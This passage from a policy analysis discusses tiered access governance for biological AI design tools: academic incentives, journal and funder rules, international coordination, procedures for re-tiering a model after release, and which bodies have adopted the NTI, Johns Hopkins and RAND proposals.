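Free computing would attract some developers more than others. Most models in the newer Epoch AI survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and many models that size can run on a university group's own hardware. Such a group might need a person to check applications more than it needs a bigger computer. A platform that also supplied staff would help more, but funders would have to keep paying for it after the original research grant ended.

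Money would not solve the problem of academic credit. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* notes that promotion committees took years to be persuaded to value open-source software. It also expresses doubt that many academic laboratories will adopt NTI's recommendations, partly because of the long-term cost of hosting. Only 3.8% of the models that Epoch AI surveyed were available solely through an API.

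Shared platforms could help a little here. Carter and Butchello suggest that these platforms let developers track how people use their tools. A scientist applying for promotion could then report how many laboratories relied on a model, which may impress a committee more than the number of anonymous downloads.

Journals could do more by relaxing their rules on openness. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science set a precedent for a compromise in October 2025, when they announced tiered access to data and tools from a DNA screening study they had published in *Science*. If journals wrote such arrangements into their standard policies, authors would not have to negotiate each one. Funders would need to change their rules too, because many of those NTI asks to pay for managed access require their researchers to share everything openly.

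### Developers in other countries

The United States and China together produce most of the models in the newer Epoch AI survey. Of the 865 models with information about their developers, 29% involved organisations from more than one country. A rule in one country would therefore miss many developers and could leave partners on the same project with different duties.

Johns Hopkins comes closest to giving restrictions legal force, but its plans depend on Congress and American agencies. NTI's approach could more easily apply internationally, since anyone can adopt a voluntary framework and NTI's working group on evaluation includes Chinese and European members. But NTI can't compel any developer to comply. RAND's Index covers tools from many countries, so a government could learn from it that a worrying tool exists abroad, but would gain no power over that tool.

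Feldman and colleagues suggest that US research agencies could make grants conditional on checks like theirs, and that the government could place export controls on the most capable models. Grant conditions would reach universities quickly but would not cover privately funded work. Export controls could keep an American model from spreading abroad, but they would not stop a foreign team from building its own, and they might obstruct the collaborations that prepare for pandemics. The international vaccine collaboration in NTI's case studies worried that export rules could make its databases and models hard to share.

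GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce biological risks. A small model that only designs proteins would normally fall outside that requirement. The providers it does cover have considerable freedom to choose their methods, so officials struggle to compare the results.

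International bodies are not ready to fill this gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that international committees trying to set guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology have struggled with too little funding and weak enforcement. A full treaty on access tiers therefore seems unlikely soon. The countries with the most developers could start with something narrower, such as a shared description of the few kinds of model that nobody should release in full. The Johns Hopkins list of capabilities would suit this better than NTI's four levels, because governments would have fewer boundaries to negotiate.

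### Moving a tool to another tier

A tool's risk level can become wrong after release, for example if another laboratory shows that the tool's designs work, someone fine-tunes it in a worrying way, or a host discovers an attempt at misuse. Carter and Butchello expect the guidance on risk levels to change, but they give no procedure for changing a particular tool's level. They also don't say who would collect reports of suspicious activity from different hosts and decide whether a tool's level should change.

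RAND comes closest to keeping access restrictions current, because its planned observatory could reveal that a tool's rating was out of date. But RAND has not said that it would notify the developer, who is best able to change access quickly. Pannu proposes updating the capabilities of concern every six months, but someone would still have to apply the revised definitions to models already in use.

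The effect of moving a tool to a higher level after release would depend on how the developer had released it. An API host could introduce stricter checks the same day. A developer who had let registered users download a level 2 model could stop new downloads and write to existing users, but could not make them delete their copies. If the licence allowed changes after release, the developer could at least withdraw permission to share the model. A level 1 developer would not know whom to contact. Besides limiting access, NTI's registration rule would therefore let developers reach users after release.

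A short procedure could work. The developer would name a person to receive reports. Events such as new laboratory results, a suspected case of misuse or a large improvement in agents would prompt a review. The developer would then pause new downloads, finish the review by a fixed date and tell users the result.

Developers also need a way to loosen restrictions if a model turns out to be less capable than they feared or public tools overtake it. Continued checks would then inconvenience scientists for little benefit. The Johns Hopkins exception for outbreaks loosens restrictions on data, but nobody has proposed an equivalent rule for models.

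### Who has adopted the proposals

As of early December 2026, no government, journal or hosting platform appears to have formally adopted any of the three schemes. Among funders, CEPI has come closest, with its plan for tiered access on the vaccine platform it is building. That plan follows NTI's general approach, but CEPI has not committed to NTI's four levels.

Researchers have adopted the Index's categories of tool more quickly than the rules. NTI adapted the categories for its misuse scenarios, and Epoch AI later adapted them for its survey. Shared categories should make later studies easier to compare, but they don't restrict access to any tool.

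On 24 October 2026, the British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* announced an independent organisation that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, including trusted access to their models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide access to its biological models, and Google DeepMind will seek to do the same with its specialised science models.

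These arrangements give selected defenders access to powerful systems, which all three institutions would support. But the Cabinet Office announced no tiers for biological design tools and no duties for their developers. A British university group that finished a new protein model the following week could still decide for itself whether to release the weights.
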